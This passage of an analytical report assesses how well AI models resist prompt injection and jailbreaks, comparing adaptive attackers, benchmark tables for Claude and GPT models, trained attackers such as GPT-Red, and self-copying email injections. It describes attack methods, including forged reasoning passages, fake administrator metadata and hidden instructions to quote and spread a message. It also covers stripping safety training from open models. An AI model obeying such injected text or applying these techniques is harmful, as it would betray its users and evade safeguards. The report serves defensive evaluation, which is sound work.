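| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

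GPT-5 Mini looks perfectly secure against the fixed template, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attacker broke it in about half to four fifths of cases. Protect AI's rates cover a slightly different set of cases, so its 81% doesn't mean the filter made attacks more likely to succeed. PIGuard held up best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 74% to 39%.

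SecAlign-70B gives the clearest measure of how much a fixed set of attacks can overstate a newly trained model's resistance, because Meta made it by training Llama-3.3 70B further against injection. That training cut the fixed template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the search attacker's only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries the search attacker needed before a first success rose from 14 to 37, which is still few for an automated attacker.

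Differences between models also shrank but did not disappear. With no defence added, GPT-5 Mini was still the hardest model to break, and successful attacks on it took a median of 58 queries, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would bring a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too. But their search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so they suggest running several searches in parallel rather than one long one.

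Attackers also did better when they knew how a defence worked. Against MELON on Llama-3.3, the search attacker's success rate rose from 76% when it wasn't told about the defence to 95% when it was given the details. Developers can't count on keeping such details secret for long, and MELON's were already in a published paper.

### What people found that the search missed

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the search attacker in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because many people attacked each scenario independently, while the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer that tests only with an automated attacker may therefore miss weaknesses that a large enough crowd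 would find.

Many of the successful attacks disguised the harmful action as a company policy or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. A filter that blocked every such message would also block much ordinary office email. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much either, since the agent already treats the harmful action as part of that request. OpenAI's example of an email falsely claiming authorisation works the same way, and more capable models may still be vulnerable to such attacks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 review of an Anthropic system card, reports better resistance to indirect injection but lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1.

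For a forecaster, the main limit of *The Attacker Moves Second* is that it tests whether someone can break a defence, not what resources that takes. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, as is normal in security research. They left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading untrusted text. Their attacks would have failed against such designs in most scenarios, though these designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models.

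### Better attackers against the same Claude models

Anthropic's reports contain several cases in which the attacker improved while the model stayed the same. After the 2025 version of Shade failed to break Opus 4.5 in computer use with thinking on, Gray Swan produced a stronger version. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 shows that the new attacker broke Opus 4.5 in 78.6% of scenarios. Opus 4.6 also went from 0% to 78.6% when the attacker improved.

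A widely reported contrast between Opus 4.6's results in coding and in computer use may reflect a difference in attackers more than a difference between the two kinds of work. VentureBeat wrote that attacks on the model failed every time in coding, but that the same attack succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts in a graphical interface. The two tests actually used different attacks. The coding result came from a test that Anthropic had not yet strengthened, and the computer-use result came from the new attacker. Against the old computer-use attacker, Opus 4.6 with thinking on also had a perfect score.

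In coding and browsing too, stronger attacks later succeeded where earlier ones had mostly stopped working. By the time of Opus 4.8, the standard version of Shade could no longer find successful coding attacks against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version, which succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of scenarios. In browsing, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 had fallen to nearly 0% on an automated test. Professional attackers then developed new attacks in more complex web environments, and these succeeded in 31.5% of attempts.

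An attack success rate near zero therefore shows that a model resists the particular attacker it was tested against, but the next attacker may do far better. Anyone who extrapolates a falling success rate towards zero is assuming that attackers will stop improving.

### Successive Claude models against the same attackers

Measuring whether the models themselves have improved requires testing different models against the same attacker. The table compares seven Claude models this way, roughly in order of release, with thinking on and no safeguards. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios broken. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in browsing.

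| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% (36 of 40) | 12.0% (6 of 14) | 50.7% (98 of 129) |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% (0 of 40) | 0.43% (3 of 14) | 5.9% (18 of 129) |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% (24 of 40) | 0.46% (1 of 14) | 40.0% (101 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
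| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

In the computer-use results, resistance rose, fell and rose again across four Opus models. Shade broke Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios, Opus 4.7 in one of 14, Opus 4.8 in half and Opus 5 in one of 14. Opus 5 only returned to the level of Opus 4.7, but the results would look like steady improvement if Opus 4.7 were left out.

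The drop in resistance may have been partly deliberate. Opus 4.8 was less likely than its predecessor to mistake harmless content for an attack and interrupt legitimate work, and Anthropic considers it a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms. An email assistant also fails when it refuses to act on a genuine message from its owner's manager. Customers complain about interruptions, so a developer may sometimes accept less resistance to reduce them, even when it knows how to avoid that loss. A forecast based only on technical progress would leave out such decisions.

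The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also slightly uncertain, because the February table and the later ones have no model in common whose results could confirm that the test stayed the same. A rate of 78.6% does match 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic said in February that all its future reports would use the stronger attacker. According to the Opus 4.8 report, its test uses the attacker from the Opus 4.7 report.

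With only 14 scenarios, chance could also explain some of the gaps between models. For example, if Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were equally vulnerable, a gap as large as 11 against seven would still appear about 24% of the time. If the same were true of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, a gap as large as seven against one would appear only about 3% of the time, so the improvement between those two models is probably real, at least for this attacker.

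### Whether the coding attacker flatters the newest models

In coding, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, a drop of 92%. The attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses in Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models by training on them, and Opus 4.8 may share more of those weaknesses than Opus 5 does. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 4.6's coding results aren't directly comparable with the others because the attacker had trained on that model.

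Gray Swan's live contests, in which experts attack each model directly, provide a partial check. Each person can submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody can raise a model's attack success rate by resending an attack that works. The next table compares Shade's results with those of the contest that included Sonnet 5. The two tests use different scenarios, so the useful comparison is the gap between two models on each test.

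| Models compared | Shade | Live contest |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | 12.71%, 0.31% | 3.3%, 0.1% |
| Coding: Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | 7.03%, 0.31% | 0.41%, 0.1% |
| Computer use: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | 12.0%, 2.25% | 0.45%, 0.07% |
| Computer use: Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | 7.14%, 2.25% | 0.07%, 0.07% |

Sonnet 5's improvement on Sonnet 4.6 is good evidence that a new model can be much harder to hijack even when attackers work on it directly. In coding, the improvement is about 40-fold against Shade and about 30-fold against people. In computer use, it is five- or sixfold against both.

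The gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 is much less consistent, shrinking from 23-fold to about fourfold in coding and disappearing in computer use. Opus 4.8 seems unusually weak against Shade, perhaps because Shade had trained on closely related models. If so, a good part of the apparent improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may also be specific to Shade. A live contest could settle this, but Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it released the model.

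None of these tests is fully independent, because Gray Swan sells this kind of security testing and Anthropic decides which results to publish. The comparisons between Claude models are probably more trustworthy than those between companies, since the same interests apply to every model in the table.

### A smaller model that did far better in browsing

The largest gap in the Claude results is evidence against the idea that more capable models are safer. Without safeguards, attackers in the browsing test hijacked Sonnet 5 in 0.93% of attempts and the more capable Mythos 5 in 29.7%. These rates imply about 12 successes against Sonnet 5 and 383 against Mythos 5, out of 1,290 attempts each, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In the scenarios where any attack on Mythos 5 succeeded, more than half of the attempts did.

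Differences in training are the most likely cause of Mythos 5's higher rate, though Anthropic's reports on Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 don't explain the results. Mythos 5 may be better at finishing what the attacker asks for, but that probably doesn't account for the gap, because Opus 5 performs about as well on many capability tests and its rate was only 3.70%. Release date doesn't explain the gap either, since the newer Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and the older Mythos Preview (5.9%) all had lower rates than Mythos 5.

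Professional attackers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. For those other models, the "adaptive" test therefore works much like a fixed attack set, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may miss weaknesses specific to them. Mythos 5's high rate of successful attacks is still solid evidence of a weakness, but Sonnet 5's low rate is weaker evidence of strength, because nobody developed browsing attacks against Sonnet 5 for this test.

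In other tests, Mythos 5 did better than the cheaper model in computer use and on the IPI benchmark, and the two were close in coding. They can't be compared in the live contest because Mythos 5 wasn't in it, as Anthropic had withdrawn the model in response to a US government export-control directive. The browsing result therefore shows that a company can release a more capable model that is about 30 times easier to hijack in one kind of work than a cheaper model it releases soon afterwards, but not that smaller models are safer in general.

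Anthropic's products add safeguards, so their users face lower rates than these. The 0% rate behind The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, applies only with those safeguards on.

### How closely the tests resemble real attacks

Anthropic's tests use what it calls a "deliberately permissive threat model". The attacker can prepare for the exact scenarios in the test and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic says real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt makes detection more likely. The computer-use scenarios are also simplified, and the agent can always find the planted instruction. In real use, an agent may never open the page that contains it.

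These are good reasons to think an ordinary injection succeeds less often than the tests suggest, but they are less reassuring about a determined attacker. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model, connect it to a mailbox and practise in private. An attacker can fail 199 times there and send the target only the version that worked. The developer might notice the practice, but the target wouldn't. The attacker's setup won't match the target's exactly, so some attacks will fail, but others will carry over, as the reusable template in the Arena did.

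Results on fixed attack sets are therefore a reasonable guide to mass-produced attacks, but adaptive results are a better guide for someone whose mailbox an expert would spend a few days attacking.

### Six thousand failed emails

The email assistant built on Opus 4.6 withstood about 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets in a public challenge, which seems to support a more optimistic view. Unlike most benchmarks, the challenge used a working assistant and real people.

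Opus 4.6's other results support Willison's caution about relying on such a system. In computer use, the improved version of Shade hijacked the same model in 17.8% of single attempts. Attacks on an email assistant may well be harder, so the two results don't contradict each other. But even in the computer-use test, all 200 attempts failed in three of the 14 scenarios. The email challenge had one assistant and one kind of goal, so it resembles a single scenario in which the attacks happened to fail. It gives little evidence about whether the assistant would also resist attacks meant to make it delete a message or leave a deadline out of a summary.

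The number of emails can also overstate how hard a test was. Six thousand messages from people trying familiar tricks may be easier for a model to resist than 200 from an attacker that learns from every failure. In computer use, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded until Gray Swan improved the attacker.

### Checking a reported adaptive result

These questions help to decide how much weight a result deserves:

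1. **Which models did the attacker practise on?** If it practised only on older models, treat a low rate for the new one as a minimum.
2. **Does at least one model appear in both the old and the new results?** Without one, a change of attacker can look like a change in the models.
3. **Did the attacker learn from failed attempts against this model?** Sending 200 prepared attacks is a weaker test than revising one attack 200 times.
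4. **Did the attacker know about the defences?** Assume that a serious attacker will find out.
5. **Did skilled people attack the model directly, and how many?** An automated attacker can miss weaknesses that a crowd finds.
6. **How many scenarios were there?** With 14, a single scenario moves the result by seven percentage points.
7. **Did someone check the successes?** In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.
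8. **How well did the agent do its ordinary work?** A model that treats every email as suspicious will score well on injection and be of little use.
9. **Who ran the test, and what do they sell?** Developers benefit from low rates, and security vendors often benefit from high ones.

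## Whether automated attackers will outpace training against them

As language models improve, the abilities that might let an email assistant recognize a hostile message also let another model write a more convincing one. Whether attacks on next year's assistants succeed more or less often therefore depends on whether attackers or developers improve faster.

### What the capability gap predicts

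Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this question by having language models try to jailbreak each other. They tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 open models as attackers and 29 targets, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Models with safety training usually refuse to help with an attack, so they first removed that training from the attackers, using only about 1,500 harmful examples. Each attacker then wrote prompts much as a human tester would, using four published methods, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

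The researchers measured capability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro. They converted each score p to log-odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For the median target,

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds 31% of the time. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% for much more capable attackers and zero for much less capable ones. Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how well human testers will do, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and never improve. The rates in this table are illustrations calculated from their formula.

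| Case | Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person attacks a weaker model | 89.8% | 80% | 64% |
| The same person attacks a stronger model | 89.8% | 95% | 11% |
| The same person attacks a still stronger model | 89.8% | 98% | 2% |
| A model attacks a stronger model | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Both models improve | 90% | 95% | 11% |
| Only the attacker improves | 90% | 90% | 31% |
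| The attacker improves again | 95% | 90% | 62% |

When attackers and models improve at a similar pace, the attack success rate hardly changes. Human testers succeed less often over time because their ability stays fixed while the models improve. If a business keeps an old model in its email assistant, automated attackers succeed more often because they improve while the model stays the same.

Every row of the table extrapolates beyond the study's data, because the best attacker scored only about 62%. The curve also leaves out four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect these models had unusually heavy safety training, and later Llama releases returned to the general pattern. A developer can apparently make a model much more resistant than the curve predicts, but its later models may not keep that advantage.

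The study covers only jailbreaks, which is a bigger problem for forecasting injection. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a small 4-billion-parameter model to write and revise injections against three agents without added defences. With up to 248 attempts at each of 40 tasks, it hijacked Llama-3.1-8B in 17.5% of them, the much more capable Qwen3.6-27B in 70%, and GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5%. If the jailbreak curve applied here, Qwen should have been harder to hijack than Llama. Llama's weakness as an agent explains some of the difference, because it completed only 40% of ordinary tasks while Qwen completed 94%. But GPT-OSS-20B completed just 51% and was still hijacked most often. Three models are too few to establish a different law for injection, but these results are a good reason not to assume that the jailbreak law applies.

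### Training a model to attack

Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve could also fail if someone trained a weak model into a strong attacker, because the model's MMLU-Pro score would not reflect the change. At the time, attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer targets. OpenAI has since trained a much more versatile attacker, announced in *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026). The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains how it works.

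GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defenders train at the same time. In each round, a defender gets an ordinary task, such as answering email, and the attacker gets a malicious goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. The attacker may edit one piece of untrusted content, such as the body of an email. It tries out drafts on the defender, revises them based on the defender's responses and submits a final version. Automated checks reject any attack that alters something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.

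As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger attacks. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it produced search results containing a passage forged to look like the defender's own reasoning. The passage cited an invented policy and concluded that the defender had to upload some files. Some defenders mistook the passage for their own reasoning and complied.

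OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent commercial model. To see what the training added, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Because GPT-Red was built from GPT-5.5, the two presumably have similar general knowledge, and a forecast based on capability scores would miss the difference. *PISmith* (2026), from another research project, reports that its trained attacker reached a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano on a test where every prewritten attack failed.

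In OpenAI's copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. People did better than an automated search in a 2025 comparison by Nasr and colleagues, but that study counted a scenario as a success for people if anyone in a large crowd broke it. OpenAI's figure for people appears to be an average over their attacks. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

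GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, sets its prices and talks to customers on Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real one with fabricated metadata that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

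### Whether resistance to one attacker carries over

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company says GPT-5.6 Sol fails OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test one sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. Forged-reasoning attacks, which could succeed 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, now succeed less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also reports that the model lost no ordinary capability and does not refuse more legitimate requests. These are large improvements, but mostly against the attacker the model trained with.

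Wallace and colleagues tested whether the resistance would extend to attacks and tasks left out of training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. After training, GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Grading errors keep any model from reaching 100%, and the researchers chose hard attacks. Still, GPT-5.6 did much worse on these tests than on GPT-Red's direct injections, where it failed 0.05% of the time, so the training carries over only in part.

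Tests with human-written attacks support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that people had written for the 2025 Arena. But on Gray Swan's newer IPI benchmark, attacks succeeded almost as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against GPT-5.5, even though GPT-Red could reliably break GPT-5.5 and rarely breaks GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, so it could miss a modest improvement, but it should have detected one as large as OpenAI's tests suggest.

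Changing only how an attack is presented can undo some of the benefit of training. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand without changing their goals, positions or the tools they tried to misuse. The originals demanded a harmful action at once, while the new versions worked it into a plausible procedure, so that the agent made several reasonable tool calls first. The number of successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta's SecAlign, which had been trained on more explicit attacks, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, a safeguard that checks an agent's proposed actions.

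Yang and colleagues then trained agents in repeated rounds. In each round, an automated search looked for attacks that still worked, favouring those the agent was slowest to notice, and the agent trained on them. This cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% across three public benchmarks. Updating the attacks between rounds of training therefore seems to help, provided that the search keeps finding new weaknesses.

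### When more training attacks don't help

Automated attackers often find one trick that works and keep using it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described this problem and the opposite one, attacks that are original but don't work. Later, in November 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that, as a result of this repetition, agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack.

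*PIPETTE*, the study behind the report, ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, and kept every injection that worked. It then used each attacker's successful injections to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. One training method had the model copy the actions it would have taken without an attack. The other was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

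They then tested each agent on 40 new combinations from AgentDojo with three attacks it hadn't seen, two of which revised their injections over about 250 attempts. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. Its last column is for an attacker, also called PIPETTE, that He and colleagues designed to find more varied attacks.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
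|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Attacks collected on Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, yet the agents trained on its attacks did worse in three of the four comparisons. The evidence that more attacks hurt is thin. The largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, which would arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two agents were equally vulnerable, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks each. The study shows that thousands of extra attacks can bring no visible benefit, but it doesn't show that training against injection is worse than none, because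 all the agents had some.

He and colleagues checked whether repetition could be the reason. They had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, for example by claiming that the user's task was already complete, and built a list of recurring strategies from these descriptions. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

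PIPETTE gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy missing from its list, and its score reached about 0.60. Training on its attacks gave the best result in every row. Its collection of attacks was also the largest, so either variety or quantity could explain that result. Variety is more likely, because PISmith's collection was also large but brought no such benefit.

OpenAI had the same problem in early experiments with GPT-Red, where an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to study each one. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models and tried each successful attack on the other eight, many of the attacks didn't work.

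He and colleagues also developed a training method that scores an agent's individual words and actions, to teach the agent to ignore injections without abandoning the user's task. Combined with the varied attacks, this method cut the revising attacker's success from 92.5% to 10% against GPT-OSS-20B and from 70% to 5% against Qwen3.6-27B. That attacker was still the 4-billion-parameter model and had no instructions for dealing with PIPETTE's training. A more capable attacker that studied the defence would probably do better.

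### Injections that copy themselves

An attacker can also invent a new goal. In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a requirement that its automated attackers' injections make the agent repeat them where others could read them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the results in September.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, describes the simplest case. A user asks an assistant to reply to an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contains hidden instructions to answer in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end, supposedly so that the scheduling system can index the thread. The agent does both, and its reply carries the hidden text to the next mailbox. In a more destructive case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and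 copy the attack into a file.

OpenAI saw these attacks only in simulation, and its examples show one agent copying an injection but no second agent passing it on. The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a longer attack through Slack worked on GPT-5.5. Schneier (2024) had already described a laboratory worm that spread through email assistants using GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, although OpenAI called this type of attack novel. Willison (2026) wrote in July about Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, in which the assistant copied hidden instructions from a source document into the one it was helping to write. OpenAI's finding matters mainly because an automated attacker can now produce such injections once someone sets the goal.

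A self-copying injection keeps spreading only if each infection causes more than one new infection on average. If each infected message reaches n other assistants and each of them copies it with probability p, that average is n × p. With n = 30, a success rate of 5% gives 1.5 new infections, so the outbreak grows, while 2% gives 0.6, so it dies out. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest gain in resistance could prevent an epidemic without making any single assistant secure. People could cancel that gain by letting their assistants read and answer more of each other's messages.

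### What would put developers ahead

A developer benefits from having a better attacker than anyone else. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the aim as finding and patching exploits before criminals use them. GPT-Red can also attack a model before its release, often with access to the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which few outsiders would have. This lead could shrink, because published papers explain how to train such attackers. Matching GPT-Red's scale would be expensive, but a criminal needs only a few working attacks.

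The attacks a developer trains on also have to differ in strategy. When a company announces that it trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks, a forecaster should give the number little weight unless the company also says how many distinct strategies those attacks used and tests the agent on strategies left out of training.

Finally, the developer has to retrain quickly. If outsiders discover new kinds of attack at a steady rate and each stays open until the next update, then

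kinds of attack open at any time ≈ new kinds per month × months until a fix

If attackers find two new kinds of injection a month and the developer takes three months to train against each, about six kinds are open at any time. If better automated attackers double the rate of discovery, the developer has to cut the delay to six weeks to keep that number from rising. The self-copying injections suggest that delays of months are realistic. OpenAI found them on June 27, and in late September it still described resistance to them as something it expected of future models. Retraining also doesn't protect customers who stay on an older model.

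### What would put attackers ahead

Capable open models help attackers because anyone can download one, strip out its safety training as Panfilov and colleagues did, and train it further. Developers may find it hard to withhold the skills that make a model a good attacker. In that study, success as an attacker correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because attacks rely on persuasion. Attackers may also have an advantage in compute. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, developers had to increase their compute faster than attackers did to keep the attack success rate steady, although the difference was smaller for larger models.

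Attackers also benefit from unlimited attempts. A live mailbox restricts attempts more than most benchmarks do. Willison notes that during the public challenge to the Opus 4.6 email assistant, the flood of incoming messages got the assistant's Google account suspended. An attacker can avoid such limits by practising on a copy, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. For the same number of attempts, revising each one based on the last response also works better than sending independent ones, and Wallace and colleagues found that this advantage grew with the number of attempts. Assistants built on open models are especially exposed because an attacker can run the same model on their own computer, where no company can notice the failed attempts.

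New tools create openings for attacks that earlier training may not cover. An assistant that gains access to a calendar, a screen or a shared document may never have seen an attack in that kind of content. OpenAI converts exercises that teach a model to use a tool into exercises in resisting attacks through it, including attacks hidden in images, so in principle a model can learn both skills before release. But each exercise covers only the goals and entry points that its designers thought of, and GPT-5.6's uneven results on tasks held out of its training show that these choices can matter a lot. A forecaster should therefore widen the range of a prediction whenever an assistant is about to gain a new tool, even if its record with the old ones is excellent.

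## Whether newer models are harder to jailbreak

Jailbreaks should be forecast separately, because developers can fight them with a defence that does little against prompt injection. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent has to get the model to discuss nerve agents, so a separate program can detect the subject and end the conversation. An injected request to forward three emails contains no dangerous subject to detect. Protection against jailbreaks has improved very quickly on a few dangerous subjects and much more slowly on others.

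### Hours of expert work

A user can keep asking until one attempt succeeds, so a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives these times for several models without naming them or their developers. Some are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and others are closed models, which run only on servers the developer controls.

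| What differs | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart, biological misuse) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Company (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | over 10 times as long |
| Subject (same model, other misuse or biological) | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Access (open-weight or well-defended closed) | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly fortyfold increase in six months. The tester broke the older model with an already public technique that worked on 98% of harmful requests. The newer model required a new technique, which still worked on 89%. The Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so the newer defences made attacks harder but not impossible.

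But two models are too few to establish a trend. If they came from different companies, part of the increase could be due to the company rather than the date, since the second row shows a more than tenfold gap between companies alone. Chance could also explain some of the increase, because each figure seems to come from a single search. If experts found working techniques at a constant average rate, for example, the times for two equally secure models would differ by a factor of 42 or more in about 5% of comparisons, and by a factor of ten or more in about 18%. The newer model required a new technique, which is better evidence of a real improvement than the ratio of the times.

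The UK AI Security Institute found no strong evidence that more capable models resist attacks better. In data from the 2025 agent competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. But Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak when the attacker stayed the same. Both results can be right if capability helps a little and differences in companies' effort matter much more, which is how the Institute explains the gaps it found.

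In 2026, the Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against requests for help with hacking. The Decoder reports that the Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking how well the final version worked.

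### What the model refuses and what a classifier blocks

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, makes it possible to separate the model's own resistance from the protection around it. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but adds classifiers for hacking, biology and a few other subjects. For hacking, a probe that uses little compute screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activations. If the probe flags a conversation, a second language model reviews it, and their combined results determine whether it is blocked.

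The models' own refusals have barely changed. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports how often models responded safely to plainly worded harmful requests, without added classifiers or jailbreak attempts. Mythos 5 did so 97.1% of the time, Opus 4.8 97.5% and Sonnet 4.6 97.7%. Sonnet 4.6, the oldest of the three, did best but also refused slightly more harmless requests (0.40%, against 0.03% for Mythos 5).

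The results are very different with an attacker involved and the classifiers on. Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training as an automated attacker, which tried to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%.

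Most of that drop probably comes from the classifiers, because Opus 4.8 also became much harder to jailbreak when Anthropic gave it nearly the same ones. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a public bug bounty on this version of Opus 4.8, paying outsiders for successful jailbreaks. By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They had found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on single tasks, both of which were among the simpler tasks. Participants couldn't automate their attacks or go back after being blocked, so their results aren't directly comparable with the automated attacker's.

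SecurityWeek and others cited these 1,000 hours when Fable 5 came out, but the participants were attacking a different model. A smaller private contest did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

Specialists with more time and freedom got further. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final one. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for Fable 5's final safeguards within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, but it did not work reliably for a whole task. The Institute was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned against comparing these times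 with its results for other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks in a short testing period.

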